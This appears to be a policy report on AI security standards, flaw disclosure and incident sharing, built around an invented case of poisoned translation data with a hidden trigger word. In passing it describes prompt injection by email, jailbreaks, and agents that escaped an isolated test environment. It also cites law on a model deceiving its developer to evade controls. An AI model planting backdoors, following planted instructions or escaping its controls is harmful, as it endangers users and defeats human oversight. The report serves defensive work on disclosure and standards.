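Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that began in 2014, is the best place to look for an answer. It requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt security updates, limits on user accounts, and protection against malware. For the ordinary certificate, an assessor reviews a firm's answers to a set of questions. Cyber Essentials Plus also requires the assessor to test the firm's computers.

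The British government says that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims than those without them. If that compares claims per insured organisation, those without the controls claim 12.5 times as often, which would be a remarkable result for five fairly cheap controls.

Some of the difference must come from selection, because firms choose whether to get certified and the careful ones are more likely to bother. Suppose that careful firms have a 1% chance of a claim each year and careless ones 5%, and that the certificate itself does nothing. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of the others are, the two claim rates are:

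- Certified: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%
- Uncertified: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2%

Certified firms would make 67% fewer claims, and an advertisement for the useless certificate could quote the figure truthfully.

Selection would have to be extreme to explain the full 92%, though. If carelessness were the only hidden difference, careless firms would have to claim at least 12.5 times as often as careful ones and be at least 12.5 times as common among the uncertified as among the certified, which seems unlikely. But firms can differ in several ways at once, including size and industry, and insurance claims are an imperfect measure of attacks. Small British firms that certify their whole organisation can get basic cyber insurance with their certification. If the figure covers these policies, some owners may not have claimed because they forgot they were insured.

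A better test would look at firms that were required to get certified. St James's Place, a British wealth management company, required its more than 2,800 partner businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus and reported an 80% fall in security incidents. Self-selection can't explain much of that fall, since careless partners had to take part too. However, this is a before-and-after comparison without a control group. The company may have made other improvements at the same time. It may also have acted because incidents were unusually high, in which case some fall was likely anyway.

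*Basic Cyber Hygiene: Does It Work?* (Such and colleagues, 2019) examined a sample of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet with widely available tools, and found that the Cyber Essentials controls would fully or partly deal with nearly all of them. It did not test the controls against insiders or state agencies. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' security questionnaires with their claims in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023). Of the controls it studied, hardening (turning off unneeded functions and tightening settings) had the strongest link with fewer incidents. Selection affects those results too, but they still help a buyer decide which controls to ask about.

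Together, this evidence makes it likely that basic controls prevent a good share of ordinary attacks, but it doesn't support a precise percentage. A stronger study could take a rule that requires certification for some government contracts and compare firms that only just fall under it with firms that only just fall outside it, because the two groups should otherwise be similar.

### Is there any such evidence for AI?

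No published figures appear to compare breaches or claims at AI suppliers that meet a security standard with those at suppliers that don't. The ETSI standard is only a year old, and the public incident databases don't record whether the victim was certified.

Even perfect records might not soon show whether certification reduces attacks. Suppose that certification halves a supplier's yearly chance of a serious breach, from 2% to 1%. A study would need about 2,300 certified and 2,300 uncertified suppliers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. If half of the 264 AI companies on Piao and colleagues' list were certified, the expected number of breaches would be about 1.3 among the certified companies and 2.6 among the rest, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers would do better to study the thousands of organisations that use AI, or to count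 smaller and more frequent events.

The results for ordinary cyber security may not carry over to AI either. None of the five Cyber Essentials controls stops an AI assistant from following hidden instructions in an email it is allowed to read. Installing updates quickly is usually one of the best security habits, but it exposed organisations to the malicious LiteLLM release. Cyber Essentials gives firms 14 days to install important fixes, so a firm that waited a day would have avoided the malware and still met the rule.

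The case for AI standards therefore rests mainly on individual controls. For example, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a list of approved tools and versions, which would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM release. ETSI's corresponding requirement is to follow "secure software supply chain processes", which might not include such a list, so buyers who want one should ask for it explicitly.

Researchers can at least measure whether standards change what suppliers do. The ETSI standard requires a published way for outsiders to report flaws, which 96 of the companies on that list lacked. Researchers could repeat the count in a few years. A large fall would be encouraging because it would suggest wider adoption, but it wouldn't show whether attacks had decreased.

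### Objections and replies

Critics of standards worry that a firm can satisfy the assessor without becoming safer. The ETSI standard requires a separate, technically protected environment for developing models. OpenAI ran its July tests in an isolated environment, but the agents escaped from it. An auditor who asked only whether the environment existed could have marked the requirement as met shortly before the escape. Assessors can reduce this risk by trying to break out of the environment as well as asking for a diagram of it. Cyber Essentials Plus includes hands-on testing for this reason. The ETSI standard only recommends independent security testers, but the ministries could make them compulsory in their contract.

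Standards are also slow to change. The European Standard of December 2025 came just over two years after the joint guidelines of November 2023. Specific advice can go out of date much faster. In May 2025 the NSA and its partners suggested adding clean training data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples. Results that Souly and colleagues published five months later suggest that this gives only weak protection, much less than the document implies.

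A standard is less likely to go out of date if it stays general and leaves the details to a guide that is easier to revise, as ETSI does with its technical report TR 104 128. Least privilege, for example, was good advice decades before language models existed and will probably remain so for the next generation of them. But general requirements are harder to test, which again raises the risk of box-ticking. The sensible compromise is probably to keep the goal in the standard constant and update the test attacks every few months.

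It is harder to set requirements for attacks that nobody knows how to prevent completely. No developer can promise that its model will never follow a planted instruction, so every assistant on the market would fail under a strict reading of "withstand" and pass under a loose one. A standard can still require suppliers to limit the damage and disclose the remaining risks. ETSI does some of both. It requires developers to tell the organisations running their systems about threats they can't resolve, and requires those organisations to warn their users. It also acknowledges that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even with controls in place. For the ministries, a certificate that the assistant cannot send files outside the government would be more useful than one that called the assistant "secure".

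Compliance is a bigger burden for small firms because much of its cost is fixed. A company of five has to write an incident plan and an inventory just as a company of 5,000 does. If the work costs €50,000, that is 10% of yearly revenue for a firm with sales of €500,000, but only 0.01% for a firm with sales of €500 million. Some small developers would leave the market, and more customers would then depend on the same few suppliers, which would make a single compromise more damaging. The data guidance could have a similar effect, because few small developers can vet text from the open web.

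Costs vary by standard. A very small firm can get a basic Cyber Essentials certificate for a few hundred pounds, plus the cost of fixing any problems it finds. The ETSI standard lets organisations that run AI systems consider a control's cost when deciding how to treat a risk. If large providers did more of the work, as the 2023 guidelines urge, a small firm that builds on their models could rely on their tests and document only its own additions. That would be fair if the provider's tests covered how the small firm uses the model.

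### What differing national rules cost

Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) predicts that firms using AI agents will face growing demands from sources including American procurement rules, NIST's work on agents, the EU AI Act, a new Chinese policy and incident-reporting laws.

Suppose the ministries' supplier has to pass a separate €40,000 assessment in each of the ten countries. The total is €400,000, although nine of the assessments mostly repeat the first. If the other nine countries accepted the first result and charged €2,000 each for registration, the total would be €58,000. The supplier could use some of the €342,000 saved to hire experts to attack the assistant, which would probably help the ministries more than nine extra reports.

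Contradictory rules are worse than repeated ones. If one country requires suppliers to keep users' prompts for a year and another requires them to delete prompts within 30 days, suppliers have to maintain two versions of the product. Each version gets less testing, and a fix for one may not work on the other. Suppliers may decide that a small country with unusual rules isn't worth serving.

Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own scheme but accepts another's certificate as proof that a product meets some or all of its requirements. Governments have to agree on which requirements are equivalent and trust each other's assessors.

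In October 2022, Singapore and Germany agreed to recognise each other's security labels for smart consumer devices, such as cameras. Singapore's label has four levels. The first two require only a declaration from the manufacturer, while the third and fourth require laboratory tests. Germany's label has a single level and also relies on the manufacturer's declaration. Singapore treats a device with the German label as meeting its second level, and Germany accepts devices with Singapore's label at the second level or above. Neither country had to lower its requirements or copy the other's scheme. A German manufacturer that wants Singapore's third level still has to pay for the tests.

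The agreement was easier to reach because both labels draw on an earlier ETSI standard for consumer devices, EN 303 645. That standard grew out of a British code of practice, which ETSI turned into a specification and then a European Standard. The AI standard has followed the same path so far, so a similar agreement on AI labels is plausible.

AI systems would be harder to label than cameras. An assessor can check that a camera has no universal default password, and the result will usually hold until the manufacturer changes the design. An assistant's resistance to planted instructions can change whenever the supplier updates the model, adds a tool, or sends some requests to an older model, as Anthropic's screening did. Countries could start by recognising each other's checks on features that rarely change, such as permissions, signed files and a working address for reporting flaws, and test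 resistance to attack more often. They would also need a fast way to withdraw a certificate everywhere, because if one country's assessor wrongly passed the assistant, all ten ministries would rely on the same mistake.

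## How does a report of an AI incident or flaw reach those who need it?

A country can withdraw a bad certificate only after somebody reports the flaw, and the person who finds it may work for a company on another continent. Software makers, outside researchers and national response teams have spent about thirty years working out how to share reports of flaws. Reports of AI flaws can use many of the same routes, but they often don't fit the existing forms, and several of the routes designed for AI are still only planned.

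### One report from discovery to repair

Suppose a translation company in Rotterdam trains its model partly on a free collection of bilingual web pages published by volunteers. The Portuguese supplier of the ministries' assistant uses the same collection, as do a shipping firm in Japan and a software company in California. An attacker has planted 300 pages in version 4.2 of the collection that translate "shall" as "may" whenever they mention a certain strait.

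1. Detection: a client complains about one word in a confidential draft. An engineer tests 50 sentences that name the strait and 50 that don't. The error appears in 46 of the sentences with the name and in none of the others. The engineer then finds the 300 pages in the training data.
2. First notice: that afternoon the company writes privately to the volunteers and to the Dutch national CSIRT, a public team that receives such reports and warns others. It admits that it doesn't know who planted the pages.
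3. Checking: the volunteers find the pages in version 4.2 but not in 4.1. A university laboratory trains a small model on each version, and only the model trained on 4.2 makes the error.
4. Removing sensitive details: the company replaces the client's sentences with invented ones and deletes names from its logs.
5. Distribution: the Dutch team sends the report to the national teams of Portugal, Japan and the United States, which look for users in their own countries.
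6. Repair: the volunteers publish version 4.3 without the pages. Each company retrains its model or finds another fix, tests it with the strait's name, and tells its customers. The Dutch team then publishes a notice for everybody else.

Reports of AI incidents and flaws reach those who need them through coordinated disclosure. *CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reduces this process to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: "What should I do about this?" and "Who else needs to know, and when?" The process ends when there is nothing left to do and nobody else who needs to know.

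Distribution is probably the weakest step. Anyone can download a free dataset without giving a name, so the national teams have no list of users. If they reach 60% of the companies that trained on the collection, and those companies tell 60% of their customers, only about 36% of customers hear about it. A supplier that records where its data came from can at least check quickly whether it used version 4.2.

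AI models also take longer to fix than ordinary software. Deleting the pages from the collection does not change a model already trained on them, and retraining a large model can take months. Until the model is retrained, the Portuguese supplier could have a person check every translation that mentions the strait.

### What to put in the report and what to leave out

| Field | In this case | National teams and volunteers | Other users of the data | Public |
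|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected item | Version 4.2 and its hash | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effect | "Shall" becomes "may" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How often | 46 of 50 with the trigger, 0 of 50 without | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Temporary fix | Remove the pages, check affected translations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trigger and page addresses | The strait's name, 300 addresses | Yes | Yes | After repair |
| Test sentences | Invented replacements | Yes | Yes | After repair |
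| Finder and contact | The Rotterdam company | Yes | If it agrees | If it agrees |
| Client's name and draft | A ministry's negotiating text | No | No | No |

The client's name and draft are the most sensitive items in the case, and nobody needs them to repair a model. But removing the name may not hide the client. Suppose 200 Dutch organisations use the translation service, ten of them translate treaties, and one of those ten is negotiating about the strait. A notice that mentioned a Dutch client, a treaty and the strait would identify the ministry. The company should therefore also leave out the client's country and line of work.

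Deciding when to publish the trigger is harder, because other users need it to test their models, but anyone who learns it can set off the backdoor in a model that hasn't been repaired. A stranger could do little with a mistranslation, so the Dutch team might publish the strait's name early. If the trigger made an agent download and run a script, a longer delay would make more sense.

### Shared identifiers and formats

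Five tools help organisations in different countries handle the same report.

- CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known flaw a number, so that two companies can tell whether they are discussing the same one. Authorised organisations, often the product's maker, assign the numbers.
- CSAF (Common Security Advisory Framework) is a format for advisories that software can read. It lists the affected products and versions and the available fixes, so a company can compare an advisory with its own inventory automatically.
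- STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) describes attackers and their methods. A STIX file could link the 300 addresses to the account that planted them.
- The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may pass something on. RED means only the named recipients, AMBER their organisations and any clients who need to know, GREEN the wider community, and CLEAR anyone.
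- MITRE ATLAS gives attack techniques standard names and codes, including one for poisoning training data. Krawczyk and colleagues note that analysts can add its entries directly to the threat data they already use.

In the invented case, the Dutch team would probably label the first version AMBER. The Portuguese supplier could then warn the ministries but not post the report online. The label has no legal force of its own, so it works only if recipients respect it.

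The agencies that would handle this report already cooperate on disclosure. In July 2026, the American, Japanese, Dutch and British agencies jointly published CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide labelled CLEAR. CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release "Best Practices" Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* describes its audience as software manufacturers and online service providers, so volunteers who publish a dataset might not realise that the guide could help them.

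### Where AI flaws fit badly

Conventional tools are built for flaws that belong to a particular version of a product, appear whenever someone follows the same steps, and go away when the maker issues a patch. The poisoned collection fits fairly well, since it has a version number and a hash, and the volunteers can remove the pages. Flaws in a model's behaviour are often much harder to describe.

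A model that runs on its developer's servers can change without any visible new version. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers want to know the model, the version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name, or leave the other details to a free-text box. Even a careful user can get the name wrong. When Anthropic's screening passed coding requests from Claude Fable 5.1 to an older model, a user who reported a failure would have named Fable 5.1, which had not written the answer.

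Models also behave differently from one try to the next. If a flaw appears in 5% of conversations, someone who tries to reproduce it ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of never seeing it, and needs 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A useful report therefore gives the rate and the number of tries, as the Rotterdam company did with its 46 out of 50.

Some attacks work on several developers' models, and whoever finds one has to notify each developer separately. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass such reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly share the flaw.

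The lack of a patch is perhaps the most serious mismatch. A CSAF advisory can mark a product as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. None of these statuses describes a partial fix, such as a filter that stops most attacks. An advisory would be more informative if it named the test used and gave the attack's success rate with and without the filter, rather than only marking the product "affected" or "fixed".

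CVE has nevertheless worked for some AI flaws. Longpre and colleagues count only two CVEs related to machine learning, but they must be using a narrow definition. In 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email. CVE worked here because Microsoft controlled the whole product. It repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, but the number still gave everyone a common name for the flaw.

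### What AI vendors agree to look at

Someone who finds a flaw and knows which company to contact may learn that the company doesn't want the report. In 2025, Piao and colleagues studied 264 AI vendors, reading their disclosure policies where they had them and tracing how the AI-related policies had changed since 2018. They found that 40% of the vendors offered rewards for valid reports, and another 16% accepted reports under published rules without paying. A further 21 vendors gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws at all.

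The table shows how often these policies put selected kinds of flaw in or out of scope. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its developer's rules.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model's weights or abilities | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
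| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

Vendors were most willing to accept flaws that resembled familiar security failures. Google said it rejected jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Five policies excluded flaws that nobody could reproduce reliably, and two excluded flaws that the vendor couldn't patch. These rules make sense for deciding whom to pay, but they may also discourage people from reporting the AI flaws that fit the conventional tools worst. Some vendors avoid this by sending such reports to a separate channel.

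Only seven of the 264 vendors mention data poisoning; six accept reports of it and one excludes them. So the Rotterdam company would usually have to guess whether a vendor wanted its report.

Policies that mentioned AI were also more likely to give a timetable for replying (65%, compared with 31% of other policies) and to offer researchers some legal protection (67%, compared with 18%). Companies with experienced security teams are more likely to do all three, so these figures don't show that adding a line about AI improves a policy.

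### FLARE-AI and the OECD framework

FLARE-AI is meant to let someone who finds a problem in an AI system write one report and send it to many recipients. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

The forms ranged from seven fields, on one of OpenAI's, to 53, on MITRE ATLAS's. Three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations. Only two forms asked whether the flaw was already public, although recipients said they needed to know this to decide what to handle first. Among the experts, finders wanted short forms and recipients wanted detailed ones.

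FLARE-AI handles this disagreement by requiring six fields and showing up to 30 when relevant. The first three questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it on purpose, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the system blocks the report and directs the finder to specialist authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The answers to the first two questions determine which questions come next.

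The finder can download the finished report or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The system suggests some recipients based on the model named in the report, and sends the report by email or directly to the recipient's software. It can also convert reports into formats that work with CVE and CSAF. By default the system keeps no copy, so an attacker who broke in would not find a collection of unfixed flaws.

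Automatic routing works only if the finder fills in the fields correctly. The sample report published with FLARE-AI lists GPT-3.5-Turbo as the affected system, but according to its description, the researcher extracted part of the weights of two other OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. The mismatch is harmless here because OpenAI made all three. If another company had made Ada, a program that read only the system field would not have warned that company.

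Security researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI by filing reports on real flaws they had found, which led to clearer wording and extra options such as "unknown". Nobody has yet measured whether it produces more reports or faster repairs. The system isn't yet designed for flaws that spread through shared training data, as in the case of the poisoned collection. Longpre and colleagues leave such flaws to future work.

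The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, gives governments a standard set of 29 items for describing an AI incident, so that they can compare and combine records from different countries. Seven of the items are required. The framework covers more kinds of information than any of the other 11 systems in the FLARE-AI survey, but it has no public reporting form and places no duty on companies. Longpre and colleagues report that some countries, including the Netherlands, use it to share information internally. If Portugal used it too, its officials could match their record of the mistranslation with the Dutch one, but they would still need a technical advisory to find the 300 pages.

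### The channels and what they have delivered

| Channel | Who takes part | Status | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| National CSIRTs | Government teams, finders and makers | Operating | Advisories and coordinated fixes, mostly for ordinary software |
| CISA's AI playbook | CISA and its industry and foreign partners | Voluntary process, published January 2025 | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Leading AI developers | Sharing agreement announced March 2025 | No count of reports |
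| US government's AI-ISAC | AI companies, agencies and infrastructure operators | Planned, with no launch date | None |
| Gold Eagle | US agencies, AI developers and infrastructure operators | Operating since July 2026 | None beyond the start of intake |
| SAFE | Over 120 technology organisations | Proposed August 2026 | Draft principles |

Of these channels, only the national teams have a long record, and anyone can use them. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, people in the United States who find a flaw report it through VINCE, an online platform at Carnegie Mellon, where they can stay anonymous and still discuss the case. CERT/CC announced a successor, VINCE-NT, for September 2026 and told users that CISA would accept reports only through the new platform after 17 November.

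CISA wrote its playbook for members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its existing partnership with industry and foreign agencies. The playbook explains how members can share information about AI incidents and flaws, what protects that information, and what CISA will do when it receives a report.

The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have agreed to exchange information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. This could help counter attacks that work on several developers' models, but the exchange is confidential, and neither the Rotterdam company nor the volunteers could join it.

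An ISAC is a membership body through which organisations exchange threat information, usually within one industry, such as banking or water. In 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC for AI, which Cybersecurity Dive describes as the first for a technology instead of an industry. In February 2026 a CISA official, Nick Andersen, called the proposal a "pre-decisional memo" with no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. CISA does not appear to have announced a launch since. A private organisation with the same name already exists, according to AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). A claim that "the AI-ISAC" is operating may refer to that one.

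Gold Eagle, the coordination group that the White House (2026) announced in July, mainly handles flaws that AI tools find in ordinary software, rather than flaws in AI systems. It removes duplicate reports, checks findings and helps decide which flaws to repair first. Reports go through VINCE, and *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) states that Gold Eagle replaces neither ordinary disclosure nor incident reporting. An American who found the poisoned pages by hand would use the ordinary route.

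Sources differ on who runs Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, while *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* names the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as joint managers. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported at the launch that the administration had not said which agency would handle daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. The White House also did not name the companies taking part, but Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that they include developers of open-source AI models.

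The White House promised to receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before", but gave no figures. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, found that experts considered the promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations choose what to patch first. Such help seems plausible, because AI tools can now find flaws faster than many organisations can repair them, but it depends on companies sharing the flaws they find. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* quotes a former government security chief who doubts they will without clearer legal protection.

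CISA's role in the wider American effort is also uncertain. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the agency had no visible place on the task force in November, and that experts thought this could hamper its work with critical infrastructure operators.

Of the proposals, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) comes closest to meeting the need shown by the July break-in at Hugging Face. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a plan by members of the Open Secure AI Alliance for confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses. Organisations would notify anyone affected and review the whole system, including its tools, monitoring and human operators. They could then publish tests and detection rules for others to use. No single vendor would control the findings.

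Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that near misses would be the most valuable contributions, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. The message board that OpenAI's staff found before the break-in is a good example, though people can only share near misses they recognise. SAFE should still be considered a plan, because its backers have invited others to help write the rules.

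### When the law requires a report

All those channels are voluntary. The main legal duties usually begin only after harm has occurred or an attacker has exploited a flaw.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline after learning of it | Who receives it | Who hears next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach | The authority in the country where it happened | The European Commission |
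| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Similar harms, or a serious cyber security breach such as stolen weights | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | The Commission's AI Office | National authorities where appropriate |
| EU NIS2 Directive | A significant incident at an organisation in a listed field, such as energy, health or cloud computing | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72, final report a month later | The national CSIRT or authority | Other affected EU countries and ENISA, the EU's cyber agency |
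| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Attackers exploit a flaw in a product, or a severe incident affects its security | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72, final report later | A national CSIRT and ENISA | CSIRTs in EU countries where the product is on sale |
| US CIRCIA, once its rule takes effect | A substantial cyber incident at a critical infrastructure operator | 72 hours; 24 after a ransom payment | CISA | Other federal agencies |
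| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | State leaders and the federal government, at the office's discretion |

Article 73 has little practical effect yet because it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the main rules for those. The developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. The voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines for this duty. After the first report, signatories update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

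The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties for makers of software and devices on the EU market were due to start on 11 September 2026. A free dataset from volunteers would probably fall outside them. In the United States, CIRCIA does not bind anyone until CISA's detailed rule takes effect, and in February 2026 Andersen said only that he hoped for an announcement within weeks. Companies listed on American stock exchanges already have to tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material.

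California's threshold is high. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would probably have qualified only under the deception provision, if at all. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting.

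One incident can trigger several reporting duties at once. If an intruder stole personal data from a European cloud company that also developed a leading model, the company might have to warn its CSIRT within 24 hours, and report to its privacy regulator within 72 hours and to the AI Office within five days. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for several of the EU's reports, which would make it easier for the company to file during an attack.

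In the invented case, there might well be nobody who has to report anything on the day the engineer finds the 300 pages. Article 73 would probably not cover a translation model, and one wrong word in a draft may not be a significant incident under NIS2, although the directive lets organisations report near misses voluntarily. If the Portuguese supplier later had a significant incident, NIS2 would require the authorities to warn other affected EU countries, but not Japan or the United States. The directive allows CSIRTs to cooperate with teams outside the EU and mentions the Traffic Light Protocol, but the Japanese shipping firm would hear about the poisoned pages only if somebody chose to tell Japan.

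## Does sharing incidents make the participants safer?

A warning about the poisoned pages helps the Japanese shipping firm only if it arrives in time. Suppose an attacker sends the same malicious email to 20 organisations, one a day. The first victim detects the attack on day 2, and each of the others needs one day to act on a warning. If the victim shares the warning one day after detection, the others receive it on day 3 and are protected by the end of day 4. The attacker has hit four organisations by then, so sharing protects the other 16. If the victim's lawyers take ten days to approve the warning, the others aren't protected until the end of day 13, and sharing protects only seven.

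number protected = 20 − (day of detection + days before sharing + days to act)

If the attacker hits all 20 on the same day, sharing protects none of them. This may become more common, since the AI-assisted intrusions of 2026 took hours. A late warning can still limit the damage. For example, an organisation that heard about the LiteLLM attack a week late could replace its stolen keys.

### Why members may share too little

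Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) built the standard economic model in *Sharing information on computer systems security*. In a simplified version, two firms each want a level of protection that would cost €100,000 a year to reach alone. If they share what they learn, every euro one firm spends is worth 50 cents to the other. Each can then reach the same level by spending about €66,700, because 66,700 + 0.5 × 66,700 is roughly 100,000.

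If writing the reports takes €5,000 of staff time a year, each firm would save that amount by not sending any, because its own protection depends on the reports it receives, not those it sends. If both firms stop sending reports after cutting their budgets, each has only €66,700 worth of protection, a third less than before they agreed to share.

In the full model, sharing leads each firm to spend less on its own defence, and overall security can rise or fall. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) added competition for customers in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* and found that sharing and security spending can reinforce each other. Both results are plausible, because some reports replace a firm's own work and others make it more productive. A list of malicious web addresses saves an analyst from having to find them, but a test for a backdoor is useful only to a firm with staff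 who can run it.

A sharing group can discourage free-riding by making members contribute. The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, requires each member to share a minimum amount. A quota like this ensures a supply of reports, but a member could meet it with entries that nobody needs.

### Evidence from ordinary cyber security

Companies already buy and exchange lists of threat indicators, such as the addresses of computers that attackers use. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared the lists of two leading vendors. Even for 22 attacking groups that both vendors tracked, the lists overlapped by only 2.5% to 4.0% on average. When an indicator appeared on both, it reached the second list about a month after the first. *Quality Evaluation of Cyber Threat Intelligence Feeds* (Griffioen, Booij and Doerr, 2020) followed 24 free lists for between seven and 14 months.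 Most indicators had been active for at least 20 days before a list included them.

The small overlap is a reason to pool data, since each vendor sees threats that the other misses, but it also suggests that both miss many. If each vendor lists 1,000 addresses, 30 appear on both lists, and the vendors find addresses independently, then the attackers have about 33,000 addresses (1,000 × 1,000 / 30). The combined list would cover only 6% of them. The true coverage may be better, because vendors with customers in different regions would overlap less than chance predicts. The delay is harder to excuse, because in the example with 20 organisations, a warning that took a month would protect nobody.

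Durumeric and colleagues tested more directly whether warnings change what people do, using Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software that was made public in April 2014. Weeks later, they found about 150,000 computers that were still exposed and emailed the operators in two groups, one after the other. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) reports that 39.5% of the first group had repaired the flaw before the second group got its email, compared with 26.8% of the second group. If warnings made the same 12.7-point difference among the 16 organisations that could still protect themselves, sharing would protect only about two of them. That estimate is probably too low, because the Heartbleed operators had already ignored weeks of news coverage.

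*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) studied laws that require companies to tell people when their data has leaked. American states adopted these laws in different years, so the paper could compare states with and without them between 2002 and 2009. It estimated that the laws cut identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average. This is evidence that disclosure helps, but perhaps not through sharing between defenders. Customers who are notified can watch their bank accounts, and companies may spend more on security to avoid having to notify them, even if no other company learns how the thief got in.

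How much of this applies to AI depends on what the warning describes. An attacker can reword a planted instruction in seconds, so a list of known wordings would go out of date as quickly as a list of addresses. But a poisoned version of a dataset stays poisoned, so a warning that names the version would still be useful a year later. The Heartbleed result applies best to warnings like that one, which let recipients check whether they are affected and include instructions on what to do.

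### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976, partly in response. Pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details from the reports and sends out alerts about hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, as long as the violation did not involve a crime or an accident. The system has received about two million reports.

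The number of reports shows that people will admit mistakes to a recipient they trust, which is useful to know because companies tend to hide theirs. The number doesn't show how many crashes the system has prevented. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, cockpit warnings and training have all improved, and it is very hard to separate their effects from that of the reporting system.

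An AI version could likewise send reports to an independent recipient, remove names and offer limited protection from penalties. It would also need analysts who could recognise a pattern across companies. OpenAI's responders didn't understand the importance of the message board they found in June, but an analyst who had seen similar reports from two other developers might have.

Other parts of the system would be harder to copy. An attacker who learns what defenders know can try something else, whereas physical hazards such as mountains don't change in response to safety bulletins. The comparison therefore works better for accidents, such as agents escaping from a test, than for deliberate attacks. Airlines also fly similar aircraft for decades, while a flaw in one AI model may disappear when the developer replaces it a few months later.

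### What experts expect for AI

No published study appears to measure whether sharing AI incidents makes anyone safer. A sharing body could test this with the design used in the Heartbleed study, by sending low-risk warnings to half of its members a few days before the rest and comparing how many in each half made repairs. It should not delay urgent warnings for an experiment.

The evidence specific to AI is so far mostly expert opinion. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that several experts considered insufficient data sharing a key challenge for defenders. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues published a ranking that put "information and incident sharing" second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

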